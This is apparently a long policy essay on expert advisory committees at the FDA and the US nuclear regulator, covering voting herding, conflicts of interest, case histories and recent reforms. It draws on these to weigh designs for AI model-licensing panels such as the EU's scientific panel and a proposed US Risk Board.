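The order of voting matters because earlier votes can influence later ones. Suppose thirteen members vote in turn on a question where either answer is equally likely, and each member, judging independently, is right 70 percent of the time. If the first two vote yes, a third member whose own reading is unfavourable has two opinions against one and does best to vote yes as well. The fourth member knows this, so learns nothing from the third vote and is in the same position. The panel can therefore vote 13–0 based on only two people's readings. If the first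 two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third member relies on their own reading, as the first did.

Under these assumptions, a panel whose members vote in turn would be wrong 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent if the same people voted at once. Economists call this herding. It happens here because each member makes sensible use of what the others have revealed, not because anyone is weak or careless.

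Ma and colleagues found that in 87 percent of the drug votes they studied from 2001 to 2010, at least two thirds of members voted the same way. They suggested that roll-call voting might have contributed, but also that experts may find most cases clear. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord, two economists, later built a statistical model to separate imitation from honest agreement in FDA panels. They concluded that some members voting in turn had followed earlier voters against their own judgment.

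Simultaneous voting takes no extra effort, so an AI authority has little reason to avoid it. A confident member can still sway the others during the discussion before the vote. To limit this, the authority could ask members to write down their views before they meet, although that may make them harder to persuade.

### Financial ties

Many of the doctors who know most about a drug have worked for its maker or for a competitor. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory panels from 2001 to 2004. They reported in 2006 that at least one member had disclosed a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drugs but would not have changed any majority.

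Genevieve Pham-Kanter's larger study, published in 2014, covered votes by nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011 and found that the kind of financial tie matters. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's drug about 52 percent of the time. Those with ties only to that company did so 63 percent of the time, and those who sat on one of its advisory boards 84 percent. Members with ties to several competing firms showed no similar tendency to favor the company. People who already admired a drug may have been more willing to advise its maker, so the money may not explain the whole difference.

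Payments can also come after a meeting, so disclosure beforehand doesn't cover them. In 2018 the journal *Science* examined 107 doctors who had voted on panels for drugs the FDA approved. Within about four years, 40 of them had received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or competitors.

Zhang and colleagues found no link between conflicts of interest on a panel and the agency's willingness to depart from the panel's advice. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because a biased vote changes the outcome only when the panel is nearly tied. Conflicts would be harder to avoid in AI, where a few companies employ or fund a large share of the people who understand frontier models.

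### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

Arguments about the panels are mostly about two cases in which the FDA approved a drug after an unfavourable vote. The two votes were very different.

Eteplirsen is a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The company Sarepta's main trial had only twelve boys. In April 2016, after dozens of patients, parents and doctors spoke, the panel voted 7–6 that the drug's effect on dystrophin, a protein these boys lack, was not reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results didn't show that the drug worked.

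Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved the drug that September, overruling her own reviewers, who had objected in writing. She said that even a small increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a rare and deadly disease. The approval required another trial to confirm the benefit, and Sarepta missed the original 2021 deadline. The European Medicines Agency refused the drug in 2018.

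If all thirteen members are equally accurate and judge independently, a 7–6 vote carries no more information than one member's opinion, because six votes on each side cancel out. Woodcock departed from very weak advice. Critics have a stronger case against the evidence, which came from twelve boys, than against her overruling the panel.

The advice on aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, was much stronger. Biogen stopped two identical trials in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its panel whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

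In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on a different ground. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The panel had never voted on that argument. At the meeting, an FDA official had told members that the agency wasn't using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit.

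Three panel members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues. That study cites the case as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation that December criticised the FDA's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. Few patients took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling it and end the confirming trial. The company cited its research priorities rather than any problem with safety or effectiveness.

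Nobody will now learn for certain whether aducanumab was a false approval. The amyloid argument looks stronger than its critics expected, because two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials. FDA panels backed both unanimously. Those trials don't show that aducanumab worked, and the agency didn't have their results in 2021.

The FDA's clearest failure was changing its reason for approval without going back to the panel. It did something similar in 2019 with the cancer drug selinexor. A panel had voted 8–5 to wait for results from a larger trial, but the agency approved the drug based on confidential early data from that trial, as MedCity News reports. The panel members had not seen that data.

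Panels can change their advice when the agency consults them again. Daval and colleagues found eight drugs on which the agency held a second vote. Panels had rejected six of them the first time and supported all six the second time. An AI statute could require a second vote whenever the authority wants to license a model on grounds or evidence that the panel never considered. A short written round might be enough if the new evidence is simple.

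Aducanumab also shows that a panel's advice can affect how a drug is used even after the regulator overrules it. Medicare and doctors could read the vote and the transcript, and they kept most patients away from the approved drug. Hospitals or insurers might refuse to use a hosted AI model that a panel had opposed, but if a model's weights were published, such refusals would not stop people who intend harm from downloading it.

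### How much time a meeting takes

Daval and colleagues found that approval came a median of 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. In the older data from Ma and colleagues, the median was 140 days when at least two thirds of the panel supported the drug and 699 days when no more than a third did.

Neither study measures how much time a panel adds. A meeting normally takes place during the FDA's ordinary review, so a large part of the 74 days would have passed anyway. Most of the 700 days probably went to new trials and applications, which the agency might have required even without a panel. For a drug that the panel supports, a fair estimate of the delay is between zero and about two months.

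The delay can be short, as it was in Replimune's case. The FDA accepted the company's third application in June 2026 and set 2 August as its target date for a decision. The panel met on 30 July, and the agency approved the drug on 6 August, four days late, after a review of about two months.

AI reviews may be even shorter. The voluntary federal review of frontier models lasts up to 30 days, and US rules normally require 15 days' public notice before an advisory committee meets. Finding members, checking their finances and writing the briefing papers would have to fit into the same 30 days. An authority could keep a standing panel of vetted members and book meeting dates in advance, cancelling those it doesn't need.

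### The panels' decline and return in 2025 and 2026

The FDA had begun using advisory panels less often before 2025. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, panels had reviewed 59 percent of the new drugs approved in 2011 and 6 percent of those approved in 2021.

The total across all products then recovered somewhat, to 29 meetings in 2023 and 38 in 2024, before falling to 14 in 2025, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. McKenzie (2026), in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, cites the investment bank Jefferies' count that the agency went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a change, because at the earlier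 rate the agency would go against three or more of seven about 9 percent of the time.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs. He called them redundant and a lot of work for companies and staff, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He preferred that experts discuss general questions, such as how to measure whether a Duchenne drug works. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, had also wanted more panels on general questions and fewer on single products, Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future* reports. But he called Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow."

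Tidmarsh's approach has some merit, because advice on how to test a whole class of products can improve many decisions and arrives before companies have spent years on the wrong trial. An AI panel could likewise settle how developers should test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, instead of hearing the argument again with each application. But general advice can't catch a mistake in a particular application, and it gives the public nothing to compare with the decision on a particular product.

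In March 2026, a senior FDA official made a harsher case against advisory committee meetings. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* reports the official's complaints that meetings were slow and expensive, that some members didn't read the papers, and that companies carefully selected the patients who spoke. STAT reported that some FDA staff also thought the agency had held unnecessary meetings, for example to give itself political cover.

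Most of these are arguments for running panels better. An agency can replace members who don't prepare and make speakers disclose who paid for their travel. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, which publishes research on public management, recommends consistent rules for which cases go to a panel, reliable wording of questions and enough time for free discussion. The complaint about time is harder to answer, because a panel that confirms what competent staff already think takes up many people's time for little gain, and nobody can know in advance which panels will do that.

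Reformers also disagree about voting. Califf pushed for fewer votes at the end of meetings, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* would require a vote whenever a panel reviews a medical product. A yes or no vote leaves out much of what members think. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that her study couldn't capture members who voted one way while expressing doubts. Yet without a vote, an agency can pick the remarks it likes from a long discussion and claim the panel agreed. Members could vote and also state how confident they are, which would preserve more of their judgment with very little extra work.

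The agency began calling panels on drugs again in spring 2026. A panel on two cancer treatments met at the end of April, the first on a drug in nine months. Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for biological products, left at about the same time, and Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. Both had sharply cut back the use of panels, although Makary had attacked the FDA in 2022 for authorising a COVID booster without consulting one. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said he wanted more panel meetings.

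The revived panels have had mixed results. The panel that reviewed Replimune's drug had only four standing members shortly before it met, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, so the agency filled the other seats with people chosen for that meeting. The day before it voted on Replimune's drug, the same committee voted 9–3 against Capricor's Duchenne treatment. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* describes a meeting at which Capricor and the FDA disagreed about which statistical analysis the panel should judge. Statisticians should settle such disputes in the weeks before a meeting, rather than leaving them to a dozen doctors who have one afternoon to vote.

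Another July panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, small protein-like molecules that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had championed. According to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026), it did so without substantive evidence that they were safe or helpful. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports. A political appointee who wants a particular answer may find a friendly panel more useful than no panel, because the vote makes the decision look independent.

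On 30 September 2026 the agency began a national search for new panel members, asking scientists to apply by 30 November for first consideration for vacant seats (FDA, 2026). On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported another change at the top of the agency in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. Some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term.

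## Requiring outside review of each licence: nuclear reactors

The FDA went nine months without calling a drug panel and needed no permission to do so. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can't drop its outside experts in the same way, because a statute has required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to review every application to build or run a commercial nuclear power reactor since 1957. In November 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change the committee's role, and the version introduced in July would end that duty.

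### How the committee works

The committee's powers come from two sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 29 creates the committee and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires it to advise on the dangers of existing and proposed reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. Section 182b lists the applications the committee must review and makes its reports part of the public record, except for classified material.

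The commissioners appoint the committee's members for four-year terms. The Act allows up to fifteen members and sets no minimum. Nine have served over the past year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. All are part-time. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) advertised a vacancy in May, it asked for a reactor specialist who could work about 100 days a year and would sell shares or give up contracts if necessary. Nuclear News' *ACRS seeking new committee member* (2026) notes that the committee reports directly to the commissioners, which matters because most of its work is checking the commission's own staff.

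A subcommittee of members who know the subject first goes through the application with the applicant and the staff, often chapter by chapter over many months. The full committee then hears a shorter version and works through a draft letter, mostly in open session. Its May 2025 meeting lasted four days, and the public could join the open parts by video or telephone. Members who disagree with the letter can attach their own comments, and the staff normally reply in writing.

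The reactor committee produces several pages of reasons, whereas an FDA panel ends with a count of votes. Written reasons let the staff answer particular points, and it is harder for them to claim support they didn't get.

### The Fermi letter of 1956

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder reactor, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more fuel than it used. The Atomic Energy Commission was then responsible for both regulating and promoting nuclear power. The commission already had a safeguards committee, though no law required one.

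The committee wrote on 6 June that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November, after its power rose in a way physicists couldn't yet fully explain. The members wanted more experiments because they worried that the larger reactor might also be unstable, and that melted fuel could collect into a mass that set off a runaway reaction and broke open the containment building.

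The Atomic Energy Commission kept the letter to itself and granted a construction permit on 4 August. Its staff knew about the uncertainties but thought the company could resolve them during construction, since it would need a separate licence to operate. Congress learned of the letter because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, mentioned it at a hearing, and the public couldn't read it until October.

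The Supreme Court accepted the argument for two-step licensing in 1961. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. An AI authority that licensed training first and release later would face the same pressure, because a developer would apply for the second licence after paying for the training run.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee in 1956, pressed for a change in the law. An act of September 1957, mainly about insurance for nuclear accidents, made the safeguards committee permanent, required it to review each reactor application and made its reports public. Publication alone would have stopped the regulator from hiding advice it had received, as it did in 1956. The review requirement was also useful because a regulator that has to publish unwelcome advice has a reason to stop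 asking for it, and the committee now had to review every application whether or not the regulator asked.

On 5 October 1966, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the Fermi reactor's core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Designers had added the plates late, to protect the bottom of the reactor vessel if fuel ever melted. The melted fuel did not collect into a mass that set off a runaway reaction, and there was no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant.

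The committee had only partly anticipated the 1966 accident. It had warned of melting, but it mainly suspected unstable power, which researchers had since traced to bending fuel rods and dealt with in the design. Nobody in 1956 had predicted a loose plate. The accident seems to support the letter's general claim, that engineers didn't yet understand this kind of reactor well enough, more than it supports the letter's specific fears.

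### Small leaks before Three Mile Island

Publishing a letter about one reactor doesn't warn the operators of other reactors. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, a tank called the pressuriser keeps the cooling water under pressure. Operators in the 1970s used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole system was full.

Carlyle Michelson was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and a consultant to the safeguards committee. In 1977 he worked out that a small leak could make the water level in the pressuriser misleading. As the pressure falls, steam forms elsewhere in the system and can hold water up in this tank, so it looks full while the core is losing water. An operator who trusted the gauge might turn off the emergency pumps.

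Jesse Ebersole, a committee member who had worked for the same power company, saw the analysis. That autumn he asked the companies planning Pebble Springs, a plant in Oregon, about small leaks. Its reactors would come from Babcock & Wilcox, which had also supplied Three Mile Island. The NRC's staff had concentrated on large pipe breaks, then the standard worst case, and had given small ones much less attention. Ebersole's questions led to a staff memo in January 1978 warning that operators might stop the emergency water too soon. The memo went to colleagues who reviewed applications, but nobody sent it to the people running reactors.

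At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The Kemeny Commission found that Michelson's analysis had reached the manufacturer, the NRC and the safeguards committee, but that utilities had received no warning. The committee deserves credit for raising the question, but also some of the blame for what followed. Ebersole had raised the problem during the review of an unbuilt plant, though it affected working plants, and the committee does not seem to have pressed the commissioners to act on it elsewhere.

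After the accident, the NRC made plants reanalyse small leaks, retrain their operators and install instruments showing how close the coolant was to boiling. It also made Michelson the first director of a new office that studied problems at working reactors.

Kemeny's panel recommended strengthening the safeguards committee by giving it more staff of its own, the right to raise any safety issue in a licensing case and demand a formal answer, and the power to start rulemaking. The panel also recommended letting the committee choose which applications to review, rather than requiring it to review every one.

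### Diluted coolant in the NuScale design

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself in an emergency without pumps. Valves open, water boils off the core, the steam condenses on the cold wall of the surrounding steel vessel, and the water runs back. In December 2019 the NRC's staff finished evaluating the design with no open items, meaning they considered no safety questions unresolved.

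The committee raised a safety concern in spring 2020. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps limit the chain reaction. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with very little boron. This diluted water could collect outside the core during an accident. If a large amount then flowed in at once, it could restart the chain reaction and possibly damage the fuel.

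The staff had asked about dilution earlier in the review but had accepted an analysis that didn't deal adequately with this way it could happen. NuScale then added small holes to the riser, the tall tube above the core, so that water rich in boron would mix with the returning water. It also changed the conditions under which the emergency valves open. In July 2020 the committee supported the design, but it wanted a future plant owner to work out how operators should recover from such an event without pushing diluted water into the core.

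This is better evidence for outside review than the other two cases, because the committee's concern led to a change before anyone built the reactor. Adding the holes to the design certainly cost less than adding them to a finished reactor would have. It is hard to estimate how much harm the change prevented, because no one has built the earlier version and later reviewers might have found the fault anyway.

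All three cases are well known because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample of the committee's work. A fair test would also count the letters that agreed with the staff and the objections that cost money but achieved nothing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a public index, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Letter Reports*, so a researcher could take a random sample of letters and record what the staff changed after each.

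### Time and money

A committee lengthens a review only when the regulator has to wait for it. Its work is then on what engineers call the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines the finishing date. Work done alongside those steps takes people's time but doesn't delay the review.

NuScale's review lasted about 41 months, from March 2017 to August 2020. The committee's subcommittees met during much of that time, while the staff worked on their own review. The committee's last round took seven and a half months, from the staff's evaluation in December 2019 to the committee's final letter in July 2020. It can have added no more than that to the end of the review, and it actually added less, because the staff were preparing their final report in the same months and NuScale was correcting a genuine fault. The review still finished within its planned 42 months.

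Other reviews suggest a short wait. For Hermes, a test reactor that Kairos Power planned in Tennessee, the committee wrote its letter in May 2023 and the staff finished their safety evaluation in June. The permit followed in December, after an environmental review and a compulsory hearing. Such hearings take place even if nobody objects. Representative Kim Schrier said in July 2026 that they had delayed three advanced-reactor applications, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*. For the Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* (2025) gives 20 November 2025 as the date of the committee's meeting. The staff finished their safety evaluation on 1 December.

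The direct cost of the committee's review is modest. Nine members working 100 days each provide 900 days a year, roughly the work of four full-time people. The applicant's engineers and the NRC's staff also spend time preparing for meetings. The Vanguard USA reports the NRC's estimate that ending several of the committee's functions would save $16.1 million in total, or between $354,018 and $390,058 a year depending on the discount rate. The annual saving would pay for one or two senior engineers. By comparison, NuScale says it spent more than $500 million developing its design and application.

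Delay can cost far more. A company that has borrowed $1 billion at 6 percent pays $5 million in interest each month, which is about thirteen years of the NRC's estimated savings. Such a company would therefore gain more from a reform that shortened the last round by a month than from one that halved the committee's budget.

### The 2025 order and what followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, on 23 May 2025. Section 4(b) ordered the committee to reduce its personnel and functions to the minimum its statutory duties require, and to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." The order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The committee began applying the new direction that June, according to its minutes.

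An executive order can't repeal a statute, so new reactor applications still go to the committee. The NRC changed what it could through its own regulations. On 17 November 2026 it published a rule under which the committee would no longer receive applications to renew old reactors' licences or review the agency's safety research every three years. The committee's reviews would also exclude subjects such as physical security and emergency planning outside the plant, though the commissioners could still ask for a particular study. The committee would have at least seven members.

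The rule would also end the committee's power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days, though this would save little time on any licence. Kemeny's panel had wanted this kind of power after Three Mile Island. It also addresses the weakness in the Michelson case, because a committee that finds a problem affecting many plants needs a way to raise it outside a single application.

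The NRC described the change as non-controversial and used a fast procedure called a direct final rule. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) criticises the procedure as a shortcut that gives the change less scrutiny than ordinary rulemaking. The description "non-controversial" is hard to reconcile with the House subcommittee's July meeting, where a bill on the same subject produced the sharpest split of the session.

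That bill, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, goes further than the rule. Under the bill as introduced, the committee would review an application only if the NRC specifically asked, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9613 (119th) Bill Overview*. The House passed it in the week of 9 November (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and it now awaits action in the Senate.

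The bill's Republican sponsor, Diana Harshbarger, makes a reasonable case. Congress created the committee when nuclear power was largely untested and regulators had few experts of their own. The Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* argues that the NRC has since built up that expertise, and that giving every application an equivalent review could create a bottleneck that delays the committee's work on new technology. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has supported the NRC's rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). His view deserves attention because he knows the workload, but the commissioners whose rule he praised also appoint the committee's members.

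Kathy Castor, a Democrat on the subcommittee, accepted the narrower focus but opposed letting the committee review applications only at the regulator's direction. The bill would both reduce the committee's routine work, which can make it more useful, and give the regulator control of its agenda, which makes it less independent. In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) also questioned whether the NRC, which was revising its rules, oversight and organisation all at once, had evaluated the combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

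### Who should choose the applications

A committee that reviews everything has less time for each application. Suppose 30 applications arrive in a year and the members have 900 days between them. Reviewing all 30 allows 30 days each. If the regulator sends only ten, the members can spend 90 days on each. Suppose also that the chance of finding a hidden flaw after *d* days is

1 − e^(−*d*/60),

so that each extra day helps a little less than the one before. The chance is 39 percent after 30 days and 78 percent after 90.

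Under these assumptions, a committee that reviews every application finds 39 percent of the flaws the staff have missed. A committee that reviews ten applications does better only if those ten include slightly more than half of the flawed ones. If the regulator picked the ten at random, the committee would find 26 percent of the missed flaws.

Discretionary review therefore works well if the regulator can tell where its own staff are likely to have gone wrong. Novelty is a sensible guide, and a regulator using it would have sent both Fermi and NuScale to the committee. But it might well have missed Pebble Springs, which was to use a larger version of a familiar reactor. The weakness Ebersole asked about in that case was present in ordinary plants, and the staff had neglected it partly because small leaks seemed less serious than large ones.

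Pressure to approve an application quickly makes the regulator even less reliable at deciding whether to seek outside review, because a commissioner in a hurry has little reason to ask for a public letter that may criticise the application. The FDA's record gives this worry some support, since its use of panels fell sharply under officials who disliked them. Compulsory review can also improve applications in which the committee finds no problems, because engineers who expect hard questions may check their work more carefully. However, committee members who spend most of their time on routine applications may start to approve them out of habit.

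Kemeny's proposal avoids part of this trade-off by letting the committee choose which applications to review in depth. Members could spend three days on each of the 30 applications, which would take 90 of their 900 days and leave 81 days for each of the ten they picked. They could still pick badly, but the people whose work they were checking would no longer make the choice.

Harshbarger's argument about the NRC's expertise supports the opposite conclusion for a new AI authority, which would resemble the nuclear regulator of 1957 more than today's NRC. Its staff would be inexperienced, and almost every frontier model would have some ability that earlier ones lacked, so limiting review to "novel" models would exclude very few. A statute could require a full outside review before a developer publishes a model's weights and let the committee decide which other applications to review after a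 brief look at each. Congress could relax the requirement for full review once there was a record of how often the committee found something the authority's staff had missed.

An AI committee could not follow the reactor committee's timetable. Subcommittee meetings can be spread over months when a review takes three years, but a 30-day review of an AI model could end before the staff had finished an evaluation for the committee to comment on. An AI committee would have to read the developer's evidence at the same time as the staff, starting in the first week.

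## Choosing members for an AI advisory committee

A committee that has to start reviewing a developer's evidence in the first week needs members who already understand frontier models. Many people with that knowledge work for a developer, own shares in one or hope that one will hire them. University researchers have fewer such ties, but some depend on developers for grants, computing time or early access to a model. The nuclear regulator can ask a candidate to sell shares or give up contracts and still find engineers with decades of reactor experience. An AI authority would find this harder because frontier AI is too young to have many retired experts.

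### Ties to developers

The simplest remedy is to exclude anyone with a tie to a developer, but the committee then loses their knowledge. As a hypothetical example, suppose five members decide by majority whether to recommend a licence, and outsiders each judge a model correctly 65 percent of the time, independently of the other members. Five outsiders will recommend 23.5 percent of unsafe models. If two engineers from developers, who are right 85 percent of the time, replace two of the outsiders and vote honestly, the figure falls to 11.9 percent. If the engineers always vote yes, it rises to 72.5 percent, because an unsafe model is then recommended whenever at least one of the three outsiders makes a mistake.

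This danger is smaller if the engineers have seats but no votes, like the industry representatives on FDA drug panels. If the engineers' explanations raise each outsider's accuracy to 75 percent, the three outsiders will recommend 15.6 percent of unsafe models. If the engineers mislead them and accuracy drops to 55 percent, they will recommend 42.5 percent, which is bad but still much better than 72.5 percent.

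Recusal, where a member steps aside from cases that affect their own interests, works less well when there are only a few developers. An OpenAI engineer can sit out OpenAI's application, but OpenAI may also gain if the committee turns down Google or Anthropic. If the rule covers competitors too, the engineer will sit out nearly every case. Recusal also fails on general questions, such as how to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because the answer affects every developer.

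Disclosure is easy and doesn't exclude anyone from the committee, but it relies on people discounting biased advice by the right amount. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

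An authority could also hire members full time, make them sell their shares and pay them enough to do without consulting work. Paying twelve members $400,000 each would cost $4.8 million a year. But people who stop working with new models will fall behind quickly, and well-paid members may still hope for a higher salary at a developer later. Banning them from working for a developer for a year after they leave would help with that, but would also put off some younger candidates.

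The best combination is probably to keep developers' employees and shareholders from voting, let their engineers speak at meetings, and publish everyone's interests. The committee would still be short of expertise unless its voting members could check what the engineers tell them.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU relies mainly on excluding people with ties to AI companies. Article 68 of the AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their two-year terms, from being employed by any company that provides AI systems or models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any other interests that might compromise their independence, including the interests of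 close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

These restrictions don't cover earlier or later jobs. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI, and a stricter rule would have deprived the panel of their inside knowledge. But a member could join a developer the day after leaving the panel. The restrictions also don't ban shares outright, so the Commission has to judge whether a declared holding is a problem.

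The European Commission chooses members from people who answer a public call. No country may have more than three members, and at least four fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. On the Commission's list of the 60 members, 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the limit. These quotas shrink an already small pool of experts. They may also slightly reduce correlated error, because they make it harder to fill the panel from a few well-known research groups that think alike.

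The Commission pays members only for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may also prepare a warning about a model on their own initiative, but without pay. This incentive is strange because the body's most important job is to notice what the regulator has missed.

The Act calls such a warning a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk," which bring extra duties for the developer. Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the alert to state the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or seek restrictions on it. An alert doesn't stop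 a release by itself. If the AI Office refuses a request from the panel for information, it must give reasons, but no clause requires it to explain why it has closed an alert.

Sending an alert takes a majority of all the panel's members, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are full, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members take part, 69 percent of them have to agree. A "silence procedure," under which a proposal passes unless enough people object by a deadline, might make alerts easier to send. The panel writes its own voting rules, but its secretariat, which the Commission provides, has to agree to them.

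The regulation has no clause on minority views. If 30 members thought a model was dangerous and 30 did not, the panel could not send an alert, and no rule would entitle the first 30 to publish their reasons. A minority has more power to seek evidence. The person leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer if a third of the members back the request, and any three members can ask the chair for a hearing with outside groups.

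Recruitment took longer than the Commission had planned. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its full powers began in August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) records that it appointed the members on 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

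The panel doesn't appear to have sent a qualified alert since. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't mention an alert. The members may not have needed one, since the AI Office was already investigating.

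### Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would let people from developers vote. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* lists the bill as introduced on 21 July 2026, with no co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards.

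The Board would design the tests that determine which abilities make a model a serious risk, and recommend good practice on matters such as cybersecurity, but it would not license models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill doesn't make release depend on the agency finishing its tests. A biased Board could still do a lot of harm, because a test that is too easy would let every developer's models through, rather than only the model in a single application.

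Five officials would each choose at least one member: the directors of the standards institute, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint outside experts, some affiliated with developers and some not. The clause literally requires each expert to be both affiliated and unaffiliated, which is presumably a drafting mistake. The bill also doesn't set the number of seats for either group, which is a more serious problem. A Secretary could appoint ten experts from developers and one from a university, although the general law on advisory committees would still require a fair balance.

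Members would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties, and stay out of discussions and votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit." It is unclear how this would apply to a board that writes general tests. An easier test benefits every developer, so a broad reading would exclude every affiliated member from the Board's main work, while a narrow one would rarely exclude anyone.

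Decisions would need a majority of those present and voting, and the Board would set its own quorum. On a board of fifteen with a quorum of eight, five people could approve a test. As in the EU, no clause gives outvoted members a right to publish their reasons.

| | EU scientific panel | Warner's Risk Board |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 60 | At least five agency nominees plus outside experts, with no upper limit |
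| Who chooses | European Commission | Five officials, one of whom also picks the outside experts |
| Developers' employees | Excluded | Included, with votes |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Up to three years, renewable once |
| Votes needed | Majority of all members for an alert | Majority of those present and voting |
| Main power | Warning and advising about models | Designing tests |

Warner has also promoted a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner said he would keep trying. Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

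### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

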